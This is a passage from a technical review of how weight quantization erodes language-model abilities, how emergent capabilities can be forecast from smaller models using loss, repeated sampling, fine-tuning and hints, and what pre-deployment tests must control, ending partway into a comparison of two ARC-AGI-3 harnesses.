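Fine-tuning before rounding did not help much at 2 bits. Fine-tuning all of LLaMA-7B's weights on worked solutions raised its GSM8K score from 13.1% to 38.0%. Rounding the fine-tuned weights to 4 bits lowered the score to 35.7%, but rounding them to 2 bits lowered it to 2.6%.

Fine-tuning after rounding helped the largest model a good deal. The researchers froze the 2-bit weights and trained a small set of added weights with LoRA:

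| Model at 2 bits | MMLU before | MMLU after | Original model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 3.8% | 7.4% | 34.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 14.8% | 28.9% | 45.9% |
| LLaMA-65B | 22.6% | 44.4% | 63.0% |

The added weights came to only 0.15% of LLaMA-65B's parameters. It is hard to see how so few could have held the answers to an examination in 57 subjects, so much of the knowledge had probably survived rounding in a form that the model could not use. For LLaMA-7B there is no sign of this. (The fine-tuned LLaMA-65B narrowly beat the 16-bit LLaMA-13B on MMLU without solved examples, by 42.0% to 41.4%, but lost to it with five examples.)

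### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write much longer solutions than LLaMA did, so a slightly higher error rate per step does more damage. Ruikang Liu and colleagues tested seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Six were Qwen and Llama models trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and the seventh was QwQ-32B, trained by reinforcement learning.

Here too, models kept most of their reasoning ability at 4 bits. Rounding only the weights usually lowered scores by a point or less, though the smallest model lost 1.4 points on average over five benchmarks. At 3 bits, its average fell from 48.7% to 38.1% with GPTQ and to 32.1% with AWQ, a method that protects the weights that act on large activations.

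Quantization lowered scores more on harder tests. On AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, the drop was up to four times as large as on GSM8K. One possible reason is that AIME problems need longer solutions. Another is that these models solve most GSM8K problems easily, so a slightly weaker model still gets them right, whereas many AIME problems are at the limit of their ability. A developer who tested a quantized model only on easy problems could miss most of the damage.

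A quantized model may be able to solve a problem even when its final answer is wrong. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) finds that in up to 52% of failures, the quantized model reached the right answer partway through, then abandoned it and started again instead of stopping. The researchers gave the original and the quantized model the same partial solution and compared their probabilities for the next token. The tokens "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning, were among those that differed most.

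The 52% is the highest figure they report. They describe quantization as worsening a habit that reasoning models already have, so some of these failures would probably have happened without quantization. It is also unclear how common the problem is under mild quantization. Ruikang Liu and colleagues found that quantized models wrote longer answers only after aggressive rounding, mostly in small models.

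### The fall between 3 and 2 bits

Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, looked at agents. He tested three models at six precisions on 67 tasks that involved calling tools, for example to look up a city's weather, convert the temperature and report the result. The requests were mostly in Polish, while the names of the tools and their options were in English. All three models collapsed at the same point:

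| Model | Solved at 3 bits | Solved at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 22.4% | 1.5% |

At 2 bits, the 7-billion-parameter model typically generated about 9,100 tokens before failing, while the 11-billion-parameter model usually gave a made-up answer at the first step.

An earlier version of this test put the collapse between 4 and 3 bits. Some of its correct answers were decimals such as 7.76, so a model that sensibly rounded an intermediate result got the wrong final digits and failed. After Prejzner replaced these numbers, the difference between 4 and 3 bits was no longer statistically significant. Scoring can therefore change the precision at which an ability seems to disappear, just as it can create an apparent jump in ability as models get larger. The corrected result is fairly convincing for these models,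 but two of the three are closely related, and all the tasks use one simulated weather service.

Ziyang Ma and others reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 article on phase transitions in compression. According to Gupta, they place the limit for quantization at 3 bits across several model families. They also report sudden collapses when developers remove 55% to 65% of individual weights, or 30% to 45% of larger units such as attention heads.

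They explain that a network has redundant capacity, so it can absorb damage until that capacity runs out and performance collapses. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), traces much of this redundancy to the way each transformer layer adds a correction to the previous layer's result. If the correction is small, removing it changes little. They cite an experiment in which Llama-2-70B kept a high MMLU score after losing 40% of its layers.

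A simple calculation can show how spare capacity produces a threshold in rounding. A model chooses the token with the highest internal score. Suppose the right token leads the next best by 2 points, and rounding adds a random, bell-curved error to that lead. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.4, the wrong token overtakes the right one about once in 3.5 million times. Going from 4 bits to 2 makes the rounding steps five times as wide. If the error grows by the same factor, to a standard deviation of 2, the wrong token overtakes the right one about once in six times. The chance of getting ten such tokens right in a row then falls from nearly 100% to 18%.

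In this example the error grows smoothly and only the model's choices change abruptly. There is some evidence for both patterns. In *Compression Laws for Large Language Models*, Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025) removed parts of models in over 1,000 experiments and found that loss rose smoothly, with the square of the compression ratio. They did not study quantization. As evidence of abrupt change, *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* reports that compression past some threshold often makes models less certain of their answers, though the effect is weaker in larger models. Accuracy can stay the same while this happens, because the right answer still ranks first, but by a smaller margin.

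The "threshold" may be a steep but gradual decline, though. Moving from 3 bits to 2 multiplies the squared rounding error by more than five, so such a decline would look sudden in tests that use only whole numbers of bits. Similarly, the gap in GPT-3's model sizes could make a steady rise look like a jump.

### Getting below 3 bits without retraining

A limit of 3 bits is not a law about large models. LLaMA-65B failed at 2 bits, but *Large Language Model Compression with Global Rank and Sparsity Optimization* (2025) describes a method, CALDERA, that gets below 3 bits per parameter on models with up to 70 billion. Five billion extra parameters are unlikely to explain the difference. CALDERA stores each weight matrix as the sum of two parts:

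W ≈ Q + L × R

Q is a coarsely rounded matrix. L and R are two thin matrices whose product, a low-rank term, can restore part of what the rounding lost. They take little storage. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a rank-64 correction has about a million numbers, compared with 67 million in the full matrix. At 16 bits each, they add a quarter of a bit per weight. GPTQ, as used on LLaMA-65B, had no such correction.

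*Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining two compression methods, low-rank decomposition and quantization, did significant extra damage in experiments. It also claims to prove that the two methods are not orthogonal. Ma and others, in Gupta's summary, treat pruning, quantization and low-rank decomposition as drawing on three "orthogonal" kinds of redundancy. If that were strictly true, the methods' errors would add up, and a developer could predict the damage from a combination by measuring each method alone.

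Errors may not add up when compression methods are combined. For example, if a developer replaces a matrix with the product L × R and then rounds both factors, the rounding errors compound. If each factor is 50% too large, the product is 125% too large, whereas adding the errors would predict 100%. In CALDERA, the interaction can help because the low-rank term can correct the rounding. Huang and colleagues' proof does not cover pruning, so the claim about three separate kinds of redundancy may still hold for other pairs of methods. But developers have to test a combination to know what it does to a model.

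Results from 2026 suggest that the compression method can matter a lot, even at the same number of bits. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* compares compressed versions of a 27-billion-parameter model. An ordinary 2-bit version scored 88.9% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, but only 57.5% on the 2026 AIME problems. Bonsai, a version made by the company PrismML with weights limited to three values, kept its AIME score between 87.5% and 90.8%, and even a 1-bit version scored at least 87%. Losses were larger on agentic tasks and instruction following. These figures need independent confirmation, but if they hold up, compression can cause a model's score to collapse on a long reasoning test while its multiple-choice score stays high.

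### Why heavily trained models lose more

The amount of training also affects how much rounding harms a model. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Tanishq Kumar and others trained small models on different amounts of text and then rounded their weights. The more text a model of a given size was trained on, the more rounding raised its loss. Beyond some point, further training made the rounded model worse, even though the original kept improving. Xu Ouyang and others found the same pattern that year in more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints (*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*). In their fitted formula, ten times as much training text roughly triples the loss that rounding adds.

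Here is an invented example with a similar rate of growth:

| Training tokens | Loss before rounding | Loss added by rounding | Loss after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.50 | 0.02 | 2.52 |
| 1 trillion | 2.30 | 0.06 | 2.36 |
| 10 trillion | 2.20 | 0.20 | 2.40 |

The last of the three models is the best at full precision, but after rounding it is worse than a model that saw a tenth of the text. With each further increase in training, the full-precision model improves less and rounding degrades it more.

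A plausible reason is that a model stores more information in its weights as it trains, and so depends on finer differences between them. A lightly trained model would therefore lose less when its weights are rounded. Springer and colleagues found a similar effect, catastrophic overtraining, in which the harm comes from fine-tuning rather than rounding.

If so, LLaMA's good results at 4 bits may not apply to every newer model, since developers now train small models on many more tokens per parameter. So far, newer models have mostly performed well at 4 bits. Ruikang Liu and colleagues' models were based on newer and more heavily trained families than LLaMA, and *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2026) finds that Qwen3 stays competitive at moderate precisions but degrades notably at very low ones. Training length also can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA-65B saw about half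 as many tokens per parameter as LLaMA-30B, yet its perplexity at 2 bits was three times as high (78 against 25).

### Models that learn at low precision

All the collapses described so far happened in models trained with precise weights. Quantization-aware training lets a model learn with coarse ones. The training program keeps a precise copy of each weight and applies updates to it, but uses the rounded value whenever the model makes a prediction. Suppose the allowed values are −1, 0 and 1, and a precise weight is 0.30, so the model uses 0. If each update adds 0.01, the model keeps using 0 for about twenty updates. Once the weight passes 0.5, the model starts using 1, and the other weights can adapt during the rest of training.

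Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 uses these three values throughout training. Its name refers to the log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits needed to store one of three values. In 2025 Microsoft released a version with 2 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens. It scored 58% on GSM8K, close to the best full-precision models of its size. LLaMA-30B, which has fifteen times as many parameters, scored 0.2% after its weights were rounded to 2 bits, slightly more than BitNet uses. The two models were trained on very different text, so the gap between their scores does not measure the effect of precision alone. But BitNet's score shows that multi-step arithmetic does not need more than 2 bits per weight.

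*ParetoQ* (2025), by Zechun Liu and others at Meta, helps explain why post-training methods fail where they do. The team took models trained at full precision and continued training them at 1 to 4 bits. At 3 bits and above, the weights stayed close to the originals. At 2 bits and below, they changed a lot, and the models had to form largely new internal representations. This suggests that good 2-bit models exist, but their weights are usually not close to the originals. GPTQ can only search near the original weights, so it tends to succeed at 3 or 4 bits and fail at 2. The precision at which abilities disappear therefore depends on the compression method as well as the number of bits.

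The 2-bit LLaMA models show that rounding a model's weights after training can make a learned ability unusable. They don't show whether a model trained with 2-bit weights could learn the same ability, though BitNet suggests that it could for GSM8K.

Low precision may still make abilities harder to acquire. Kumar and others found that a model trained at low precision behaves like one with fewer parameters. It would then need to be larger, or to train on more text, to reach a given loss, and an ability that depends on loss would appear at a larger size. It is not yet known whether the ability would also appear at the same loss. Repeating Du and colleagues' experiment with three-valued weights would test this. If MMLU scores again began to rise at a loss of about 2.2, precision would affect only how much training a model needs to reach that loss.

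## Can an ability be forecast before the large model is trained?

To forecast a large model's score, a developer extends the trend in smaller models' scores. Models at chance level have no trend to extend. Suppose that two models, trained with 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, get nothing right on a test of 250 problems. Both of these invented curves fit that result, because each predicts less than one right answer:

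| Training computation | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| 10²² FLOP | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 27% | 2% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 98% | 12% |

A real forecast failed in the same way. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the AIME scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. The curve predicted a score of nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scores 12%.

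A better forecast needs a measurement that changes while the score stays flat. Wu and Lo tried the separate trends for easy and hard questions. Others have used the loss, success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect, and how small models respond to fine-tuning or hints.

### Forecasting the score from the loss

Loss keeps falling while a score is at chance, so many forecasts have two stages. The developer fits a scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its training computation, and a second curve that predicts its score from its loss. Extending the scaling law to the large model's computation gives an expected loss, which the second curve converts into an expected score.

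The second curve is useful only if some of the models used to fit it score above chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues list several forecasts that meet this condition, including those by Yangyi Chen and others, Meta's 2024 Llama 3 report, and the "model ladders" of Akshita Bhagia and others. The last two use the loss on the test's own answers, which is closer to the ability being tested than the average loss on ordinary text.

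To test the method without such models, they applied it to Delphi, an open series of models trained with one recipe, using 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest scores 25.9% on GSM8K, and those below 10²² FLOP score 2% or less. With both curves fitted to the small models, the forecast stayed near zero at every scale and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. The loss followed a clear trend, but the second curve could be fitted only to scores near zero.

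Adding eleven stronger models from other developers fixed the second curve but showed how sensitive the forecast is to errors in the first. If a fall of 0.05 in the loss raises the score from 27% to 50%, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss becomes an error of 23 percentage points in the score. Delphi's largest model lies close to the steepest part of the second curve, where such errors change the score most. A developer training the strongest model yet also has no stronger models to add to the second curve.

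The first curve also depends on how well the developer trained the small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the losses of models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings (such as the learning rate) at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a scaling law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

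Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Some failed forecasts may therefore come from badly tuned small models. But the researchers warn that even with good tuning, extending the curve compounds small errors. They also have to assume that models trained on the same text have equal abilities when their losses are equal.

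### Why the loss is a loose guide to the score

On multiple-choice tests, the loss on the right answer leaves out something that affects the score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from one to the other:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option.
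2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options.
4. Give one point if the right option has the highest result, and none otherwise.

For each question, they measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training computation within a family of models. On ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step, but for only 40% at the third step, where the wrong options enter. The fourth step weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not restore the correlation lost at the third step. They found similar patterns on the other tests, twelve in all, with five model families.

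The loss on the right answer does not measure how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options, and differences in this division need not cancel out over a whole test. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4 on every question. Its loss on the right answers is always 0.92, but it scores 100% if it spreads the rest evenly and 0% if it puts 0.5 on one wrong option. Average scores could still be predictable if the probability of the wrong options also changed regularly with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues found some sign of this, as the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left forecasting the probability of the wrong options to later work.

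This mechanism applies to tests with a fixed list of options. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often forecasts from loss work in general. They re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and others, which had modelled the relationship as

y = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss on a chosen text, y measures performance on the task, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or jumped.

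The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, a collection of web text, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner.

The experimental setup also affected the trends. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in another group's, perhaps partly because Gadre's version offered fewer answer choices. The yes-or-no test BoolQ showed no trend in the other group's results only because their models covered too narrow a range of losses.

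The BoolQ case is also a reason not to treat 39% as a general success rate, because some of the tasks without a trend might show one over a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. Gadre and others also found that average performance over dozens of tasks is easier to predict than performance on individual tasks. Predicting the average helps a developer who wants to know whether a model will be better overall, but not one who is worried about a single dangerous ability.

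### Measuring very small success rates

A model that scores zero may still have a small success rate that is already rising. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates by having a model try a problem until it succeeded, up to 100,000 times. If the first success comes on the 20,000th try, the estimated rate is 1/20,000, or 0.005%.

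Their forecast uses a formula that follows from the scaling law for loss. If the loss on each token of the answer falls towards zero as a power of the number of parameters N, then

success rate ≈ e^(−c/N^α)

where c and α are fitted constants. Suppose that a model succeeds once in 100,000 tries, which makes the exponent −11.5, and that each tenfold increase in parameters halves the exponent. The success rate then rises from 0.001% to 0.3%, 5.6% and 24%. An ordinary test of a few hundred problems would probably show nothing at the first size, so this steady trend would look like a jump.

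Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different text, fitted the formula to those with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They made one forecast from average success rates and another by fitting each question separately. When successes on a question were too rare, they also used the loss on its answer.

| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from averages | Forecast from separate questions |
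|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best forecast was off by 0.05% of the actual rate, and the worst of the question-by-question forecasts, for the films, was off by 19%. These are good results, but the 2.4-billion-parameter model took only about 2.6 times as much computation to train as the largest model used for the fit. Every success rate was also 6% or lower, so the experiment did not test whether the formula can predict the steep part of the rise.

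The method works only where guessing scores almost zero. On a question with four options, guessing is right about 25% of the time, which would hide a real success rate of one in 10,000. Even on the film task, the researchers had to remove titles that are common words, such as "It", because a model could write them by accident.

Some abilities also grow faster than the formula allows. On five of eight tasks that required a model to learn an unusual pattern from examples, the trend sped up as the models grew, so extending the early trend would have given too low a forecast. According to a proof in the paper, the trend should slow down on tasks that require several steps, because the step that improves most slowly eventually limits performance on the whole task. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a network may contain two methods for solving the task, one of which is useless in small models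 but improves quickly. That method would go unnoticed until it overtook the other. This explanation fits the curves, but Hu and colleagues did not look for the two methods inside the networks.

On the remaining three tasks, the smallest models had no successes at all in 100,000 tries. That result still limits how high the success rate could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

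p ≈ 3/n

If a model never succeeds in 100 independent tries, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. With 100,000 tries, the limit falls to about 0.003%. These upper limits don't provide a trend to extrapolate. They also may not be reassuring if users can try as often as the tester did, because at a rate of 0.003%, someone who tries 100,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

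### Moving the threshold with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can raise task scores above chance in models too weak to beat chance when prompted. Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley turned this into a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned checkpoints from OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on varying numbers of task examples. With more examples, scores began to rise at a higher pre-training loss.

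For each amount of fine-tuning, they modelled the score as flat down to a certain loss E and then rising in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

They then modelled how E changes with the number of examples D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Here A, B, k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

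Suppose scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.4 after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, at 2.3 after 1,600 and at 2.2 after 400. The threshold falls by 0.1 each time the number of examples is divided by four. Dividing by four three more times leaves about six examples, so a prompt with six solved examples should start to work at a loss of about 1.9. The developer can make this estimate without having a model that has reached that loss.

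On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a grammar test), the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the loss at which scores began to rise, and often much closer. In some cases the method worked using models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach that point.

An error of 0.1 is larger than it may seem. With DeepMind's formula for loss, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about four times as much computation, even with the best balance of parameters and text. At its largest, the error could therefore be about as great as the distance the method can see ahead. (The tokenizers and training text differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

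The method forecasts when a score will start to rise, but not how high it will go. It needs training examples of the task, usually at least a few hundred. Fine-tuning on these examples can teach the model how to answer as well as reveal what it could already do. That matters less here than when a tester is judging one model, because the forecast uses how the threshold moves and doesn't treat the fine-tuned score as a measure of the model's ability before fine-tuning.

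### Giving small models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier and leave the model's parameters alone. They give it a hint whose strength, H, they can vary continuously. At H = 0 the test is the original one. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a correct solution. At H = 0.3, it sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the solution with randomly chosen words hidden. At H = 0.3, it sees 30% of the words.
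- Logit mixing lets a stronger "teacher" model influence each token as the model writes its answer.

For truncation and masking, they removed the final answer from the solutions so that the model could not simply copy it. Logit mixing uses the logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token:

mixed score = model's score + H × teacher's score

Suppose the right next token is "36". The model gives "36" a score of 1 and "15" a score of 3, while the teacher gives them 5 and 1. At H = 0.25, "15" still leads by 3.25 to 2.25, but at H = 1, "36" leads by 6 to 4.

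Almost all the Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored above 7% on GSM8K when they could see half the words of each solution as a hint. Scores rose smoothly with both hint strength and model scale, and larger models generally outscored smaller ones.

### One formula for scale and hints

A stronger hint raised scores in much the same way as a larger model did, so the researchers put both into one formula. In its simplest form,

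score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C is the logarithm of training computation to base 10, and the three β values are fitted constants. Raising H by 1 has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁. The full version adds three more constants, which allow scores to stay flat at a minimum F and to level off below 100%:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

The next table applies the simple form with invented values of 2, 8 and −47 for the constants:

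| Training computation | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.1% | 5% | 73% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.7% | 27% | 95% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 27% | 95% | 99.9% |

The first column would be almost useless to a developer who had only the two smaller models. But the other columns show how much a tenfold increase in computation helps, and comparing across a row shows how much a hint helps. In this example, a hint of 0.5 helps as much as a hundredfold increase in computation. The smaller model scores 27% with that hint, so the developer would predict 27% for a model trained with 10²³ FLOP and no hint.

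For the real forecast of GSM8K scores, the teacher was Llama 3.1 8B with the correct solution in its prompt. The researchers used logit mixing on Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the score of the 10²³-FLOP model. That model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the same smaller models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

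This method forecast much further ahead than the others, since the target took a thousand times as much computation as the largest model in the fit. Its accuracy did not depend on one lucky choice of models, because the researchers repeated the forecast with nine different sets of smaller models and the average error was 3.3 points. The largest error, 6.6 points, came from models with at most 0.03% of the target's computation.

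The forecast depended on averaging out chance differences between training runs. These results use three random seeds at each scale below the largest. With only one seed per scale, the average error rose to 10.2 points.

Truncation and masking need no teacher, so the researchers could also use them on the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. They averaged the two methods' forecasts and tested the result on AIME and on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. In 17 of 19 comparisons, including those on Delphi, the averaged forecast for the largest model in the family was more accurate than a standard curve's. It was off by 3 points for the Qwen2.5 model that the standard curve had missed by 88.

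Averaging was important on Delphi because the errors of the two methods partly cancelled. Masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low over long distances, and truncation gave forecasts that were much too high. There is no guarantee that these errors will cancel on another test.

### What makes a hint informative

Making a test easier is not enough. Suppose that the tester simply gives the model the right answer with probability H. A model whose unaided score is a then scores

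H + (1 − H) × a

Every model with an unaided score of zero would get exactly H, so the hinted scores could not show which model was closer to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that this holds for any hint whose effect depends only on the unaided score. A useful hint must leave part of the problem for the model to solve, so that a model with part of the ability gains more from it than a model with none.

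Giving a model more tries also works like a hint, and each doubling of the number of tries counts as one step. This usually gave better forecasts than the standard curve, but worse ones than combining truncation and masking.

Hints can also give misleading results. With logit mixing on AIME, smaller Qwen2.5 models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same H. The smaller models' scores differed less between tokens, so the teacher's scores changed which token was chosen more often. Rescaling the teacher's scores largely fixed this, but the researchers chose that correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

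### Limits of the hinted forecasts

The method needs either a correct, readable solution to each problem or a stronger teacher. The researchers' version of logit mixing also needs the teacher to share the model's vocabulary. A developer training the strongest model yet has no stronger teacher, but could try using an older model that is shown the solution. The researchers tried something similar with smaller Qwen and Gemma models. These teachers often referred to the hint in their answers, and the researchers describe the resulting forecasts as poor.

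Their main results exclude model families in which every model scores zero without hints and those in which every model scores above zero. The first omission matters most to someone watching for a dangerous ability. If all the chosen families eventually gain the ability, the results cannot show how often the method would forecast a rise that doesn't happen.

Delphi is the only model series designed for this kind of experiment, and its largest model was trained only once. The researchers also chose the shape of their formula after looking at results from all the models, including the largest. A harder test would be to publish a forecast before anyone trains the target model.

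Hints may be useful even when no long-range forecast is needed, because they make weak models easier to tell apart. On AIME, one hinted try per problem ranked seven models that score below 1% about as accurately as five ordinary tries. This could save a good deal of money on tests of agents. The researchers estimate that one run of a cyberattack exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000. They propose, but have not tried, giving the model the first part of a successful attack as a hint and having it finish the rest.

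### Forecasting what later training will add

Most of these methods forecast the score of a large model trained the same way as the smaller ones. Developers then train the large model further, and other people may keep improving it for years. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how high a model can score after such training, given the computation used to pre-train it.

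One study collected results for thousands of models on six tests and fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models at each level of computation should score below. For a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gives a score of 54% on the hardest questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

Curves meant to lie above the scores of 98% of models at a given amount of computation were fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. Even an error that small can matter, because if the share is 96%, twice as many models as expected beat the curve. On MATH, the scores models could reach with the same computation kept rising, so a curve fitted to older models underestimated newer ones.

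These tests covered only levels of computation that the earlier models had already reached, so they show how well the curve predicts later models of similar scale but leave its accuracy for larger models untested. Zhang and colleagues also note that a new training method could raise the limit at any level of computation.

Pre-trained models were close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Even an accurate forecast of a pre-trained model's mathematics score could therefore greatly underestimate its score after tuning.

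### Warning signs during training

Even if an ability can't be forecast before training begins, a warning during training would give a developer time to react. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this idea using tiny two-layer transformers and an artificial language. The ability was induction, which means continuing a sequence by finding an earlier copy of it in the text. Induction depends on an attention head that looks at the previous token, and this head forms first.

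In 30 runs that differed only in random seed, the head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training time up to that point. The runs gained the ability in almost exactly the order in which they formed the head. A warning based on the loss gave the same order but came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

However, the sign can appear without the ability. Howe designed a second language in which looking at the previous token is useful for another reason, and trained ten networks that could not learn induction. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten. A stricter rule, which also required some early copying behaviour, gave none.

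This result covers only very small models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. Nobody has identified a comparable early sign for something like autonomous hacking, which probably depends on many mechanisms. To find one, researchers would also need examples of networks that show the sign but never gain the ability, so they could measure how often the sign is wrong.

### Abilities nobody has thought to test

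All these methods forecast abilities that someone has already named. Repeated sampling needs a way to recognise success, fine-tuning needs examples, hints need solutions or a teacher, and Howe's method needs a known mechanism. Even an accurate forecast of GSM8K scores gives no warning of an unrelated ability that appears at the same scale.

Forecasting loss does not solve this problem, although loss reflects everything a model predicts. A developer may be able to forecast that a model will reach a loss of 1.8 without knowing what a model with that loss can do. If models with equal loss on the same text have equal abilities, studying the first model to reach 1.8 would help the developer predict what later ones can do, but the first model's abilities would still be unknown until it was trained.

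Even a forecast for a familiar test can be misleading if people find a new way to use models. LaMDA's direct answers to the MultiArith word problems barely improved with scale, while its answers with chain-of-thought prompts improved greatly. A forecast of the direct answers could have been accurate and still missed how well the largest model could do with chain-of-thought prompts.

Developers can reduce the problem by writing tests for the abilities they fear, and for the separate skills those abilities require, before any model has them. They can then try to forecast some abilities they would otherwise have missed. However, they cannot test for an ability that nobody has imagined, or calculate how often they miss such abilities.

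## What must a test before deployment control and report?

A developer can test a finished model directly instead of forecasting its scores from smaller models, but the test only shows how the model does under the conditions the tester chose. If a model solves 40% of the tasks, someone with a better prompt or more tools might get it to solve 60%. OpenAI's safety policy therefore treats the result of any one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, according to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

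Researchers use the word elicitation for the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computation that bring out what a model can do. Such conditions can change a score completely. Adding one sentence to the prompt more than quadrupled GPT-3's score on arithmetic word problems, and rounding LLaMA-30B's weights to 2 bits cut its GSM8K score almost to zero. (A score can also be too high, because the model saw the answers in training or because the tester reported the luckiest of many runs. It is a lower bound only if the tester has ruled this out.)

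A test should also control and report the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. Extra attempts help most when the user can recognise success. A person trying to break into a computer knows when an attempt has worked, but a patient who asks for a diagnosis ten times can't tell which answer is right.

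An average score doesn't show how much extra attempts would help. Suppose one model always solves the same 20 tasks out of 100, and another solves every task one time in five. Both score 20% with one attempt per task. With ten attempts per task, the first still solves only 20% of the tasks, while the second solves about 89% at least once. To tell them apart, a tester has to run each task several times and report how often the model solved each one.

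### One model with two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same benchmark on the same day, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by the nonprofit foundation ARC Prize. The foundation's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3 (unrelated to the ARC science questions), consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the goal and how the game works by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model finished 60% of the games.

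A language model needs a program, called a harness, to play such a game. The harness shows the model the current state of the game, passes on its next action and controls how much of the past it can see. ARC Prize used two:

- The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to choose what to keep in its notes.
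- The provider adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for long conversations. The model's private reasoning carries over from one request to the next, and a step called compaction shortens the conversation when it gets too long.

Suppose the model works out on move 30 that a door opens only while a block is on a switch. The adapter keeps that reasoning available on move 31, but with the standard harness the model has to work it out again unless it wrote it down.

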